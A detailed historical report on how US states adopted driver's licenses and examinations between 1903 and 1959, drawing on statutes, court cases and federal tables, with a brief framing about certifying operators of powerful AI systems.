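# Driver licensing and testing in the United States, 1903 to 1959, and what it suggests for certifying operators of powerful AI systems

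## What a driver's license is, and how the states adopted it

A driver's license is a state's permission for a named person to drive a motor vehicle on public roads. The state can refuse, suspend or revoke it. Massachusetts and Missouri passed the first license laws in the United States in 1903, and Rhode Island became the first state to examine its drivers in 1908, according to *Driver License Administration Requirements and Fees* (Teets, 1996), a survey for the Federal Highway Administration. Every state has required a license since 1954 and an examination since 1959, according to the agency's *Driver Licensing*.

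For much of that time, many Americans drove without ever showing anyone that they could. How this changed is relevant again because governments and AI companies now face a similar choice about whether people should have to qualify before operating powerful AI systems.

### Registration, license, examination, suspension

Early motor laws contained several requirements that are easy to confuse. Registration enters a vehicle and its owner in a public record but does not determine who may drive. New York began registering vehicles in 1901, the earliest year listed in the Federal Highway Administration's *Year in Which Motor Vehicles Were First Registered* (1997). By 1915 nearly every state registered vehicles, but only eleven licensed drivers.

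North Carolina's first statewide motor law, of 1909, shows how little registration could do about a bad driver. As John Fries Blair described it in Popular Government (1946), the magazine of the University of North Carolina's Institute of Government, the car's owner applied to the Secretary of State, received a number on a small metal disc, and supplied his own plates. Because drivers had no licenses to take away, the law punished a third conviction by canceling the car owner's registration certificate for six months.

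A driver's license attaches to a person. Without a test, it may certify very little. According to *Driver's Licenses* (Powell, 2006), North Carolina issued its first statewide licenses, under an act of 1935, on the applicant's own word that he or she was an experienced and careful driver. Even so, the state has the driver's name on file and can revoke such a license.

Many early laws also distinguished chauffeurs, who were paid to drive, from operators, who were all other drivers. Some legislatures regulated chauffeurs first. From 1925 North Carolina required anyone who carried passengers or goods for pay to be at least eighteen, pass an examination and hold a permit that the Secretary of State could revoke for cause. Other drivers in the state needed no state license for another ten years.

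An examination is a test of knowledge, eyesight or driving that a person must pass before the state issues a license. Rhode Island's 1908 examination was the first for drivers in general. The newspaper article *About Twenty Haywood People Take Drivers License Test Daily* (Conway, 1954) describes a later one in the mountains of North Carolina. Applicants looked into a machine that checked their eyesight, depth perception and color vision. They identified road signs and answered twenty questions. Then they drove with an examiner in the car, giving hand signals, turning corners, backing up, starting on a hill, stopping in an emergency and parking. Both local examiners had been in collisions while an applicant was driving. Applicants needed a score of 70 to pass the road test, and failing to stop at an intersection meant rejection whatever the score. About three-quarters of applicants passed.

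Suspension takes a license away for a set time, while revocation cancels it, so the holder must apply again. North Carolina had an early form of suspension before it had licenses. From 1925 a judge could ban a convicted drunk driver from driving for up to twelve months, and from 1927 the judge had to impose a ban. Under the 1935 act, a suspension could last at most one year and a revocation had to last at least one, according to *The New Drivers' License Law* (1935), a guide for readers of The Pilot, a small-town newspaper. The state could suspend a license for habitual recklessness or incompetence, and had to revoke one after a final conviction for manslaughter, drunk driving or leaving the scene of an accident.

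The order in which a state adopted these measures mattered. In 1931 North Carolina's legislature ordered license suspension for any driver who left a court judgment for a road accident unpaid for more than thirty days, even though the state had no statewide license. Blair called this an "anomalous and somewhat amusing thing". Some cities licensed their own residents, but a great many drivers had no license of any kind, so that part of the penalty had no effect on them.

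### Why the matter fell to the states

The Constitution leaves the general power to make rules for public safety to the states rather than Congress, which explains why the federal government did not license drivers. It does not explain why the states, rather than towns and counties, took on the job, since some towns and counties licensed drivers before their states did.

In North Carolina, traffic regulation moved from towns to counties and then to the state. Until 1905 each town regulated its own traffic and nobody regulated traffic in the countryside. Then the legislature let county commissioners set speed limits, and individual counties began to obtain their own acts. Mecklenburg County allowed eight miles an hour in business districts and twenty on country roads, while Guilford, Wake and Wayne Counties allowed six and fifteen. By 1909 so many counties wanted regulation that the legislature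 passed a single act for all of them but one.

Driver's licenses followed the same pattern a generation later. The North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Driver's Licensing Began* shows a license that the city of Raleigh issued in 1928 or 1929. Once the state had its own license, it prohibited any other driver's license or examination within the state and left cities control only of taxicab drivers. That provision dates from the 1935 act and was still in the North Carolina General Statutes' *Limitations on issuance of licenses* (2020).

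Licensing never moved from the states to the federal government, and each state still runs its own system. As more cars crossed state lines, the states relied mainly on reciprocity, in which one state accepts a license issued by another. Federal officials encouraged the states to cooperate. A national conference under Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover drew up the Uniform Vehicle Code, a set of model laws that each state could adopt or ignore, and in 1958 Congress allowed the states to form compacts on traffic safety.

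### Vehicles and deaths

The Federal Highway Administration's official series, *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), records the traffic deaths that put pressure on states to pass these laws. These are its figures for the year of the first license laws, 1920, a year near the peak of license adoption, and the year the last state began to license.

| Year | Registered vehicles | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
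|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 32,920 | 117 | 25.43 |
| 1920 | 9,239,161 | 12,155 | 25.54 |
| 1937 | 30,058,892 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1954 | 58,505,361 | 33,890 | 6.03 |

Between 1903 and 1920 the number of vehicles grew about 280-fold and the number of deaths about a hundredfold. Deaths rose because people were driving far more; the death rate per mile hardly changed. From 1920 to 1937 the rate fell by almost half, but deaths tripled because mileage grew faster than the rate fell. More people died in 1937 than in any earlier year. By 1954 the country had nearly twice as many vehicles as in 1937 and about a tenth fewer deaths. These figures don't separate the effect of licensing from the effects of everything else that changed on the roads in those years.

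The earliest figures are somewhat uncertain. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, which draws on a separate count, gives 4,200 deaths in 1913, close to the highway agency's 4,079. But the Council also notes that nobody was yet estimating miles driven in 1913. The per-mile rates for 1903 and the years around it must therefore be later reconstructions, and the near-identical values for 1903 and 1920 may partly reflect how statisticians estimated the missing mileage. The national series has no count of licensed drivers before 1949, when there were 59.3 million.

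### The adoption record

The standard source for the dates of the laws is the Federal Highway Administration's one-page table DL-230, *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997). It lists both years for each state but gives no totals. The totals here, and the gaps and medians further down, are this report's own calculations from the table. They cover the 48 states of the time, excluding Alaska, Hawaii and the District of Columbia.

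| By the end of | States with a license law | States with an examination |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 9 | 1 |
| 1919 | 13 | 5 |
| 1929 | 21 | 13 |
| 1939 | 44 | 33 |
| 1949 | 47 | 42 |
| 1954 | 48 | 46 |
| 1959 | 48 | 48 |

Of the first nine states to license drivers, eight were in the Northeast, from New Hampshire and Vermont down to Delaware, and the other was Missouri. Adoption then slowed, and at the end of 1929 more than half the states still let anyone drive without a state license. In the 1930s, 23 of the 48 states adopted license laws, six of them in 1935. Three more followed in the 1940s. South Dakota was last, requiring a license from 1954 and an examination from 1959.

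Many states began licensing drivers years before they began testing them. At the end of 1929, eight of the 21 states that licensed drivers did so without an examination, and ten years later eleven of 44 did. The median gap between a state's license law and its examination is 5 years. The mean is 8.25 years, raised by long waits in Missouri (49 years), Wisconsin (27), Arizona (24) and Vermont (21). Ten states, including Rhode Island, Maryland, New York and Ohio, adopted both in the same year, while eighteen took more than a decade to add an examination.

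States that adopted licensing later usually moved on to testing faster. The median gap between the two is 14 years among the 13 states that had a license law before 1920, and 3 years among the 23 that passed one in the 1930s. Part of the difference arises because a state that started in 1903 had more years in which to delay. But a legislature in the 1930s could also copy a ready-made statute that covered both licensing and testing. The *Uniform Motor Vehicle Operators' and Chauffeurs' License Act* (1930), a revised edition of one of the model laws, had a section on examining applicants.

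Popular histories often give different numbers for this period. *When was the first U.S. driver's license issued?* (Nix, 2016) gives only 24 states that required a license in 1930 and only 15 that required an examination. These figures match the federal table only if the District of Columbia and Hawaii, then a territory, are counted as states. Without them, the figures are 22 and 13.

### How far to trust the table

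Each entry in the table is a single year, which leaves out much of the history for several states. The footnotes give some of the missing detail. New York is listed under 1924, but it had a chauffeur law from 1910, and New York City required all drivers to have a license from 1917. Michigan and Oregon also licensed chauffeurs before they licensed everyone. Massachusetts examined chauffeurs in 1907, thirteen years before other drivers. In Nevada, the counties issued licenses from 1935 until the state took over in 1941. Wisconsin had local testing from 1937, and counting that would reduce its gap from 27 years to 8.

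The footnotes are not complete either. North Carolina's permit and examination for paid drivers, of 1925, ought to be among them and is not.

The table's dates only partly match other records. Washington's license date of 1921 fits the Washington State Legislature's *Licensing and Regulating Motor Vehicle Operators* (1933), which repealed most sections of a 1921 law and set new rules for operators. The table dates Georgia's examination to 1939, but *Georgia driver's licenses began in 1937*, from the local history blog Past Tense GA, describes new drivers taking an examination under the 1937 license law. The blog also misdates Rhode Island's examination by eleven years, so it is weak evidence against a federal table.

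North Carolina's dates are harder to settle. The table gives 1935 for both its license and its examination. Powell dates the first required examinations thirteen years later, to January 1, 1948, and the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources also gives 1948.

North Carolina's driver's license law provided for examinations from the start. The Pilot reported in June 1935 that a new Safety Division would work out a method of examining people who applied after November 1. Anyone who by that date had driven for at least a year, with no traffic conviction in that time, could get a license simply by applying. This was a waiver for existing drivers, a rule that licenses people who already drive, without an examination. An amendment in the General Assembly's *1943 session laws* dealt with re-examining licensed drivers whom the Commissioner of Motor Vehicles had good cause to think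 incompetent.

Conway wrote in 1954 that the examination program under the 1935 act had hardly existed. A later law, evidently the act of 1947, changed that by ordering the re-examination of all the state's drivers and making a road test mandatory. According to Lane-Reticker's *Driver Licensing* (1954), the 1947 program won national recognition.

The accounts disagree again about who had to take the new test. Powell says the state exempted license holders with safe records, while Conway, who was writing while the program ran, says it re-examined everyone. Popular Government (1954) also reported that drivers complained of waiting hours at the examining stations, and that a 1953 bill to allow renewal by mail had failed. Both details fit Conway's account better.

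North Carolina probably gained the legal authority to examine drivers in 1935, but a new driver there could not expect to face a test until 1948. The table records statutes, and other states may have had similar delays between statute and practice that nobody has checked. Changing only North Carolina's date to 1948 has little effect on the totals. The number of states with an examination at the end of 1939 drops from 33 to 32, and the number that adopted license and examination together drops from ten to nine. The median gap rises from 5 years to 6, and the mean from 8.25 to about 8.5.

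## New York, 1901 to 1924: paid drivers first, everyone later

New York took 23 years to go from listing car owners to examining every driver. The state began licensing drivers in 1903, 1910 or 1924, depending on which step one counts.

| Year | Law | Who had to comply | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | Chapter 531 | Owners | Register, and put their initials on the car |
| 1903 | Chapter 625 | Owners | Register, and display a number |
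| 1903 | Chapter 625 | Paid drivers | Obtain a certificate, without a test |
| 1910 | Chapter 374 | Paid drivers | Pass an examination |
| 1919 | Chapter 472 | All drivers in New York City | Pass an examination |
| 1924 | Chapter 360 | All drivers in the state | Pass an examination and hold a license |

The chapter numbers and the examination dates come from a short administrative history, the New York State Archives' *Motor Vehicles, Department of*.

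### From initials to numbers

The 1901 law required owners to register with the Secretary of State and display their initials on the back of the car in letters at least three inches high. The state did not supply the letters, so some owners fixed metal house letters to leather or wood and others painted the letters straight onto the car, according to *This Is Why Cars Have License Plates* (Fabry, 2016). By April 1902 the state had issued 1,566 registration certificates, which Fabry calls licenses.

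New York's 1901 motor law, the state's first, protected motorists at least as much as it protected the public, and motorists welcomed it. Towns had been making their own rules, and in many places drivers of cars had fewer rights than drivers of horses. Under the new law, local authorities could not ban cars from their roads or set speed limits below eight miles an hour in cities or fifteen in the country.

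Initials soon stopped working because too many owners shared the same ones. On May 15, 1903, Governor Benjamin Odell signed a law that replaced them with numbers. *New York State Registers Automobiles, Sets Speed Limits* (2013), a transcript of an article in the Cortland Evening Standard from that week, estimates that the law affected over 2,500 motorists. A first offense carried a fine of at most $50, and a third carried jail and a fine of $100 to $250. Officials in the Secretary of State's office told reporters that they would issue certificates to owners who applied but would not pursue the rest, leaving local authorities to tell them about the law.

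### Whom the 1903 law licensed

The Cortland article covered owners and speed limits but left out paid drivers. *People v. MacWilliams* (Laughlin, 1904), an opinion of the state's intermediate appeals court, quoted the act at length. The act required anyone who wished to drive "as mechanic, employe or for hire" to get a certificate. The applicant filed his name, his address and a description of the kind of machine he could drive, and paid one dollar. The Secretary of State then entered his name in an alphabetical book and issued him a numbered "operator's certificate", which he had to carry whenever he drove.

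In New York's act of 1903, the operator's certificate was for paid drivers only. An owner driving his own car needed only the car's registration, and as the act was worded, a friend or relative who drove it without pay needed no certificate. The certificate's name is misleading because later laws used "operator" for unpaid drivers.

Nobody took a test, and the Secretary of State had to issue a certificate to anyone who filed the form and paid. In that respect the certificate was more like a registration of the person than a license. But the act also let the state take drivers off the road. A first conviction under the act or a local speed ordinance suspended the right to drive for at least two weeks, a second suspended it for a month, and a third revoked it. Four speeding convictions barred a person from receiving a certificate. These penalties also applied to owners, who could lose the right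 to drive without ever having held a license.

Sources date New York's first licenses differently because some count paid drivers and others don't. The New York State Archives say that "certain motor vehicle operators" needed licenses from 1903, meaning paid drivers. A writer who counts them can put New York among the first licensing states. Nix, like many popular accounts, names only Massachusetts and Missouri for that year. The Federal Highway Administration gives 1924 because its table puts laws that covered only chauffeurs in the footnotes. Its footnote for New York gives 1910, the year of the first examination, although the state had begun issuing certificates without a test seven years earlier.

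New York's wording spread to Maryland. The state's 1904 law, as amended in 1906, defined a chauffeur with the same phrase, "mechanic, employe or for hire", according to the Maryland State Archives' *Motor Vehicles*.

### People v. MacWilliams

The numbered plates faced a constitutional challenge within months. A lower court agreed with the defendant, MacWilliams, that requiring owners to register was class legislation, meaning a law that burdens one group and spares others in the same position, because the act exempted manufacturers and dealers from registering the cars they held for sale. The objection rested on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. If the registration requirement was void, failing to display a number could not be a crime.

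The appeals court reversed that decision in February 1904. Laughlin argued that speed limits were necessary because many cars weighed several tons, could exceed a mile a minute, and shared the road with pedestrians and horses. The state could enforce those limits only if it could identify violators. A number on the back of the car let the police identify the owner, who could name the driver. It would also deter drivers from breaking the law and help hold them responsible for accidents.

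The court held that dealers, like anyone else, had to register any car they took out on the street. The act did not require them to register cars standing in a showroom, but its rule that every car on a public road must display a number had no exception. Because the court read the act this way, it did not have to decide whether the legislature could favor dealers over private owners. Laughlin added that if the act did let dealers drive without numbers, its constitutionality "might well be doubted".

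The reasoning depended on the owner knowing, and telling, who had been driving. Xenophon Huddy, a New York lawyer, thought this was a weakness. In 1909 New York kept a record of cars, while Pennsylvania kept a record of drivers, who hung their personal number on whatever car they drove. Huddy (1909) argued in *The Law of Automobiles* that the Pennsylvania system led more directly to the person wanted. He noted that motorists freely lent and exchanged number plates, and that registering cars had been of little use in finding drivers who fled after hitting someone.

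Registration also did nothing to make anyone drive better. In June 1910 an unregistered car struck Hiram Hyde as he crossed a square in Glens Falls, New York. The trial judge told the jury that an owner needed "a license to run the automobile", and that driving without one was some evidence of negligence. Sewell (1911), in *Hyde v. McCreery*, ordered a new trial because the missing registration had not contributed to the accident. He wrote that driving a car is equally dangerous whether or not anyone has registered it. The trial judge had confused registration with a driver's license, seven years after New York began issuing separate certificates to paid drivers.

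### The examination of July 1910

In 1910 the legislature added a test, but only for chauffeurs. A July 15 newspaper dispatch from New York City described one of the first sittings, run by an aide to Secretary of State Koenig. Of the city's roughly 2,500 hired chauffeurs, 500 had taken the examination the day before, and 15 percent of those had failed.

The candidates answered questions in writing, though many could barely read English. Wealthy New Yorkers had brought chauffeurs home from Europe, and the state provided interpreters to explain the questions to French, Italian, German and Spanish drivers, who answered in their own languages. All of these drivers scored very high. George Robertson, a well-known racing driver, got 100 percent.

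The aide also found that most chauffeurs were between 18 and 21 and had learned by watching cars from the street and hanging around garages. They earned more than workers in any other trade with a short apprenticeship, except waiters.

He expected that nearly a fifth of the city's drivers would have failed by the last sitting, just before August 1. The examination would become much harder after that date, so men already in the trade got an easier test than those who would enter it later. This was a smaller concession than North Carolina's 1935 waiver.

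The written test could show whether a man understood cars and the law. The dispatch does not describe any driving test, so the pass rate is poor evidence of how well the city's chauffeurs handled a car in traffic.

A chauffeur also had to wear a badge pinned conspicuously to his clothing. Only paid drivers needed the license and badge, so the police and the courts had to decide who counted as one, regardless of how well he drove. *People v. Gerhard* (Freschi, 1913) concerned a partner in a parcel delivery firm who had driven the firm's van himself. He was part owner of the van but also carried goods for pay, and the magistrate called the question novel. *People v. Fulton* (Arnold, 1916) concerned an employee of a gas and electric company who drove a company car to find faults in the system. He drove as part of a paid job, although driving was not his occupation.

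### Why paid drivers came first

Starting with chauffeurs was reasonable on safety grounds. Many were very young and self-taught, and a good number knew too little to pass an easy test. They also drove other people's cars, so the number on the plate identified the employer, who might not have been in the car. By 1909, according to Huddy, courts had settled that an owner was not liable for an injury his chauffeur caused while driving for the chauffeur's own purposes, even with the owner's permission. The victim had a claim only against the chauffeur, which gave the public some interest in whether the chauffeur could drive.

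None of this shows that chauffeurs drove worse than owners, because the state had tested hardly any owners. The closest comparison in 1910 came from a few rich men's sons who took the chauffeurs' exam as a stunt. Their papers showed that they knew more about cars than their families' drivers did, but young men who took an exam for fun were probably enthusiasts, so their results tell us little about the average owner.

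Class also mattered. In 1910 a car owner was usually well off, and his chauffeur was his servant, often a young man and sometimes an immigrant. A law that examined only the chauffeur took the owner's competence for granted. Huddy objected to this kind of distinction the year before New York's examination began. He wrote that owners and hired men were both drivers and should face the same law. As an example, he noted that some states let an arrested owner use a surety company's bond for bail but denied this to chauffeurs and to people who had hired or borrowed a car.

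The law of the time was another reason, as Chicago's case shows. On July 6, 1899, four years before any state licensed drivers, Chicago's city council passed an ordinance requiring drivers to pass an examination, whether or not they drove for pay. A three-member Board of Examiners of Operators of Automobiles judged each applicant. *Certificate for Driving an Automobile in Chicago, Illinois, 1900*, a museum record from The Henry Ford, reproduces the wording of one license. The board certified that it had examined H. Gurlitt, who had a gasoline car for private and business use, on his physical ability, his "mental qualifications" and his understanding of the machinery. It authorized him to drive on the city's streets until the end of the following April. The board could revoke a license for "carelessness" or "intemperance", according to *How the Automobile Became King in Chicago* (2020).

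On paper, this system was stricter than any New York would have for another 25 years, but it did not last. In May 1903 Albert Banker, a car dealer who also drove for pleasure, sued to stop the city from arresting him under a successor ordinance of June 1902, which fined unlicensed drivers between $5 and $25. He claimed to speak for 1,500 other owners and drivers. The Illinois Appellate Court first ruled against him on procedural grounds, then reheard the case and decided for him on February 8, 1904, a week before the New York court upheld numbered registration.

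Ball (1904), in *City of Chicago v. Banker*, gave two grounds against the ordinance. First, a city has only the powers that the state legislature grants it, and Illinois had allowed Chicago to regulate its streets and license certain occupations, but not to license private travelers. Second, the ordinance burdened one class of street users and spared the others. Ball relied on an earlier case in which 373 residents who owned bicycles had defeated a Chicago license fee on all vehicles. There the state's supreme court had reasoned that a license grants a privilege, and that a city cannot demand one for something everybody already has a right to do, such as riding along a street. The city could still limit the speed of cars and require brakes and gongs. It could also license hackmen and others who carried passengers for pay, because they used the streets for their trade.

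This distinction made paid drivers much easier to examine than other drivers. Chicago later followed it in the ordinance at issue in *City of Chicago v. Kluever*, which required an examination only of people who drove vehicles for hire. New York courts drew the same distinction. In *Rizzo v. Douglas*, Martin (1923) upheld Utica's rules against a challenge by a man whom the city had refused a taxi driver's license. The rules required taxi drivers to be over eighteen, of good moral character, competent to drive and thoroughly familiar with the traffic laws. Martin considered driving passengers for a living on public streets a privilege, so people who wanted it had to accept the city's conditions. He thought stricter conditions would do much good because there was "too much indiscriminate fast driving" in the large cities.

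The legal argument explains the cities' actions better than New York State's, because a state legislature does not get its powers from a city charter. Huddy read the Chicago decision as resting on the charter, and he reported that the highest court of Massachusetts had set it aside for that reason when it upheld a state law on registering cars. Several states were licensing private drivers by 1909, and New York's legislature could have joined them. Instead it barred its cities from licensing private drivers, who would need no license until the legislature itself chose to require one. The 1903 act excused private motorists from any local license or permit, and a fuller motor vehicle law of 1904 repeated the ban, with an exception for vehicles that carried the public for hire. Buffalo tried to charge cars for using its streets and lost in court.

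### Everyone, 1917 to 1924

The state extended the requirement to private drivers in New York City before those elsewhere. The Federal Highway Administration dates the change to 1917 and the New York State Archives to 1919. These dates could both be right, since the first is for the license and the second for the examination. If so, the examination followed the license by two years for the city's private drivers, compared with seven years for chauffeurs.

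The rest of the state followed in 1924. Chapter 360 prohibited anyone from driving on a public highway without a license as a chauffeur or operator, "whether the owner of such vehicle or otherwise". Those words ended the exemption owners had enjoyed since 1903. "Operator" now meant any driver other than a chauffeur, the reverse of its meaning on the old certificates. Nobody under eighteen could get either kind of license.

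Chauffeurs came under the new law on July 1. Other drivers outside New York City had until October 1 to comply, and the state could extend that deadline to December 1. On August 21, a sixteen-year-old boy killed someone in an accident while driving his mother's car without her or a licensed chauffeur beside him. Her insurer refused to pay because her policy did not cover drivers below the legal age. The victim's side argued that there was no legal age that day, because the new act had replaced the old age limit in July and licensing of ordinary drivers did not begin until October.

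Van Kirk (1926), in *Wagoner v. Fidelity & Casualty Co*, rejected the argument, and the insurer won. The legislature had delayed the license requirement for the sake of people who were already driving lawfully and might not have heard of the new rule, not to let children drive for a summer. Otherwise, Van Kirk pointed out, chauffeurs who had passed a test would have needed a license in August, while people who had never shown they could drive could have driven at any age.

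The Altamont Enterprise's *New Rule for Drivers In Effect on July 1* (1924) told readers that everyone at the wheel now had to carry the car's registration card, "owners as well as chauffeurs". This included a son or daughter driving the family car and a friend borrowing it for a day. The police could stop any driver at any time and ask to see the card.

Responsibility for motor vehicles also moved from the Secretary of State, whose staff had mostly filed papers in 1903, to the State Tax Department in 1921. In July 1924 the tax department's Automobile Bureau became the Bureau of Motor Vehicles, with its own commissioner. Its examiners now had to test private drivers across the state, and each gave eight road tests an hour until Commissioner Harnett reduced the number to five. Some beginners applied after three or four days of driving, and about 40 percent of applicants failed.

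## Massachusetts, Missouri and Rhode Island: licenses with and without a test

Federal records list Massachusetts and Missouri as the first states with driver's license laws, both passed in 1903, but only Massachusetts licensed drivers that year. Missouri's law charged owners for their cars, and most people there could drive without a license until 1937. Rhode Island began licensing drivers in 1908 and required a test from the start.

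### Missouri's license of 1903

In October 1905, J. L. Swagerty drove a car at twenty miles an hour along the Clayton Road in St. Louis County, where the limit was nine. A court fined him $100, the minimum under Missouri's 1903 act. The Missouri Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *State v. Swagerty* (Burgess, 1907) and printed the act in full in its opinion.

It required a license of "every person, corporation, company or co-partnership" that wished to operate an automobile. The city's license commissioner issued the license or, where there was none, the county clerk did. It cost $2 a year for each automobile, and the money went into the general road fund. The owner had to display the license number on the car and, after dark, on two lighted front lamps in figures at least three inches long.

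The act required no test, set no minimum age, and had no provision for taking a license away. A motorist who broke the law risked a fine of up to $1,000 and six months in jail, but could keep driving on the same license afterward.

This license was for the car. It covered corporations, which can't drive, and the fee depended on the number of cars, not drivers. If each driver had needed a license, two people sharing a car would have had to paint two numbers on the same lamps. The wording leaves a little doubt, because it refers to anyone "desiring to operate" an automobile, which could include someone who had borrowed one.

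The courts treated the license as a matter for the car's owner. In *State v. Cobb*, a man with a license from Marion County had driven in neighboring Ralls County. Bland (1905) ruled that a license was valid only where the official who issued it had authority, so an owner needed a new one in each county he drove through. Blair (1911) pointed out in *City of St. Louis v. Williams* that a motorist who used his car in every part of the state would have needed 115 licenses and had to display 115 numbers. This would make no sense as a check on drivers, since crossing a county line doesn't change how well a person drives.

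In 1907 the legislature replaced the county licenses with a single state registration. The owner filed a description of the car with the Secretary of State and paid $5 for a certificate and a number. If he sold the car, the registration expired.

Missouri came to license people who drove for a living. It registered chauffeurs and "registered operators", apparently people who drove as part of some other job. Everyone else needed only to be old enough. In March 1936 an assistant to the Missouri Attorney General (1936) explained that the legislature had set the minimum age at sixteen and considered the "silver livery of advised age" license enough. He had doubts about this, and found it hard to imagine anyone over ten handling a car worse than many of the adults the law allowed to drive.

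Missouri introduced the 25-cent license for all drivers the next year. According to an October opinion of the Missouri Attorney General (1937), only chauffeurs and registered operators had needed licenses before September 6, 1937. Under the new law, the state could not issue a license to anyone under sixteen or to anyone convicted of certain offenses in the past year. The application did not ask what kind of vehicle the applicant was qualified to drive, and the state still did not require a test.

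| Year | What Missouri required | Who issued it | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | A license for each car | City license commissioner or county clerk | $2 a year |
| 1907 | Registration of each car | Secretary of State | $5 |
| 1937 | A license for each driver | State commissioner | 25 cents |

In 1903, Missourians paid a public official $2 to license a car. The 25-cent fee for a driver's license came with the 1937 law. Popular accounts confuse the two laws. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *REAL ID* (2006), for example, says that Missourians lined up at the local gas station in 1903 to pay 25 cents for a driver's license.

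The Federal Highway Administration table makes a similar mistake when it dates Missouri's driver's license to 1903. Correcting the date to 1937 shortens the gap between the state's first license and its first examination from 49 years to 15. The mean gap across the 48 states falls from 8.25 years to about 7.5, and the median stays at 5. Missouri is also no longer among the first eight states to license drivers, which were all in the Northeast. The corrected date is close to those of its eight neighbors, which all passed license laws between 1929 and 1939.

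### Massachusetts and its Highway Commission

Massachusetts registered cars and licensed drivers separately from the beginning. In 1903 its legislature, the Massachusetts General Court, passed *An Act To Provide For Registering Automobiles And Motor Cycles And For Licensing Operators Thereof*. The legislature was responding to a petition that Henry Lee Higginson, a Boston banker, had filed that January, according to When and Where in Boston's *Massachusetts legislature requires automobiles to have license plates*. Owners had until September to put plates on their cars. These were the first plates that a state government issued.

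The title does not show whether "operators" meant all drivers or, as in New York that year, only paid ones. In Massachusetts it probably meant all drivers, because the federal table lists the state's license law with no footnote limiting it to chauffeurs. In 1907 the legislature also referred to licenses to operate motor vehicles "for hire", which suggests that there were also licenses for unpaid drivers.

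Massachusetts charged $2 to register a car. In *Commonwealth v. Boyd* (1905), a defendant claimed the whole act was unconstitutional. The court upheld it as a safety measure because people were likely to drive cars very fast and a badly driven car endangered everyone else on the road. The court treated the $2 as a license fee, not a tax. Missouri also charged $2 and spent the money on roads.

Private drivers in Massachusetts got their licenses without a test, as Nix notes, and continued to do so until 1920. Paid drivers had to pass a test from 1907. The Massachusetts General Court's *Resolve To Provide For The Expense Of The Examination* (1907) provided money for the Massachusetts Highway Commission to examine applicants. From 1910, New York also required a test for paid drivers but not for private ones.

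Massachusetts could also take away a license for bad driving or, under a later law, for driving a defective car. *A Motor Law With Teeth*, a newspaper column by the carmaker Walter P. Chrysler, described the later law, under which an officer who noticed a faulty light or worn-out brakes attached a summons to the car.

### What a license could do without a test

A license without a test gave the state a list of its drivers. An early Wisconsin license law required applicants to give their name, address, age, sex, height, weight, and eye and hair color. They also had to report any mental or physical defect that might affect their driving, and any earlier license that the state had suspended or revoked. These details let a police officer check that the person at the wheel was the person on the license, and let a clerk spot a driver trying to get around a revocation, neither of which a car's registration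 allowed. Utah similarly began by selling a 25-cent license to all who applied so that it could identify its drivers.

There was good reason to keep track of drivers as well as cars. Huddy quoted a Georgia court that refused to class automobiles with dangerous animals. The court thought the danger was "the ferocity of those who drive them".

Licenses also raised money. Montana began selling them in 1935, twelve years before it tested any drivers, at 50 cents for a full license and 25 cents for one that let a relative drive only the family car. It had sold about 180,000 by the end of the year, according to the Missoula Current's *Montana lawmakers argued about drivers' licenses for decades*, and the roughly $96,000 they brought in paid for the state's highway patrol and the licensing program. These figures can't both be quite right, since 180,000 licenses at 50 cents each would bring in only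 $90,000. Revenue was not always the aim. Wisconsin charged 25 cents but gave registered car owners free licenses, unless they were applying after a revocation.

Some states used the application to turn people away. Missouri's 1937 law denied licenses to children and recent offenders, which required checking only a birth date and a conviction record. The Pew Charitable Trusts article also reports that in 1921 Washington required applicants to get signatures from two people who vouched for their safe driving. This let the state screen for driving ability without examiners, but it depended on the signers' honesty.

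The most important use of such a license was that the state could revoke it. Under Missouri's 1903 act, a court could fine or jail a reckless motorist but had no license to cancel. Once Missouri licensed all its drivers, it could use the license for other purposes. In 1946 the legislature passed a Motor Vehicle Safety Responsibility Act, and the highway patrol asked the Missouri Attorney General (1946) how it applied to patrolmen in state cars. Laws of this type suspended the licenses and registrations of drivers who could not pay for the accidents they caused. North Carolina had tried something similar in 1931, before it had a statewide license to suspend. Missouri had the license by 1946 but did not examine drivers until 1952.

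### What it could not do

None of this showed whether a new driver could drive. Revocation came only after a driver had caused harm or the police had caught him breaking the law, so it could not prevent a beginner's first accident. Asking about physical defects was no substitute for an eye test, because an applicant might lie or not know how poorly he saw.

Henry Ford got his first driver's license in 1919, at 56, when Michigan began to issue them. Michigan had no examination until 1931, so for twelve years a person who had never driven could get the same license as Ford. A police officer could not have told from the two licenses which driver had any experience.

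In *A Bill Jones Double Header*, Jones remembers going with his parents to get his Missouri license on February 6, 1943, his sixteenth birthday. The people at the counter took their identification, and he and his father "sailed right through". His mother took longer. When the clerk leaned over to whisper to her, she took his face in her hands, called him "Sonny boy" and began to tell him about her baptism. Jones told this family story many years later, so some details may be embellished, but it fits the 1937 law, whose requirements were identification, a minimum age and a 25-cent fee.

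### The first test for everyone

Rhode Island has the best claim to the first statewide examination for drivers in general. Teets and the federal table agree on 1908, but the same agency published both, so they are not independent sources. Popular histories may well have taken the date from one of them.

Maryland and New Jersey have weaker claims to the first examination. Maryland introduced its license and examination together in 1910, two years after Rhode Island. New Jersey licensed drivers from 1906 but did not examine them until 1913, a year after New Hampshire began, which would make it fourth. Jalopnik's *It Took Over 50 Years For Driver's Licenses To Become Mandatory* says that New Jersey required written exams and road tests by 1913, but it also puts Rhode Island's examination first. New Jersey may have been early in using both kinds of test, which would explain why people remember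 it as the first, but this is a guess.

Rhode Island's test was the first to cover all drivers in a state. Chicago's examination of 1899 covered all drivers, but only in that city, and the Massachusetts state examination of 1907 covered only paid drivers.

In January 1908 the Rhode Island State Library's reference bureau published *Automobile laws of the New England states*, which also covered New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Of the states in the collection, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Vermont, Connecticut and New Jersey required all drivers to have a license, and Massachusetts required chauffeurs to take an examination. Rhode Island combined a license for all drivers with an examination. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that its legislators used the collection when they wrote their own law.

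Early examinations, like those in Chicago and New York, often tested a driver's knowledge of the machine. As late as 1939, the Minnesota Legislature wanted a chauffeur to have a practical knowledge of how a motor vehicle was built and how it worked, and to know enough traffic law to drive safely. A driver needed this mechanical knowledge if his car broke down far from a garage, but testing it gave little indication of how he would behave at an intersection.

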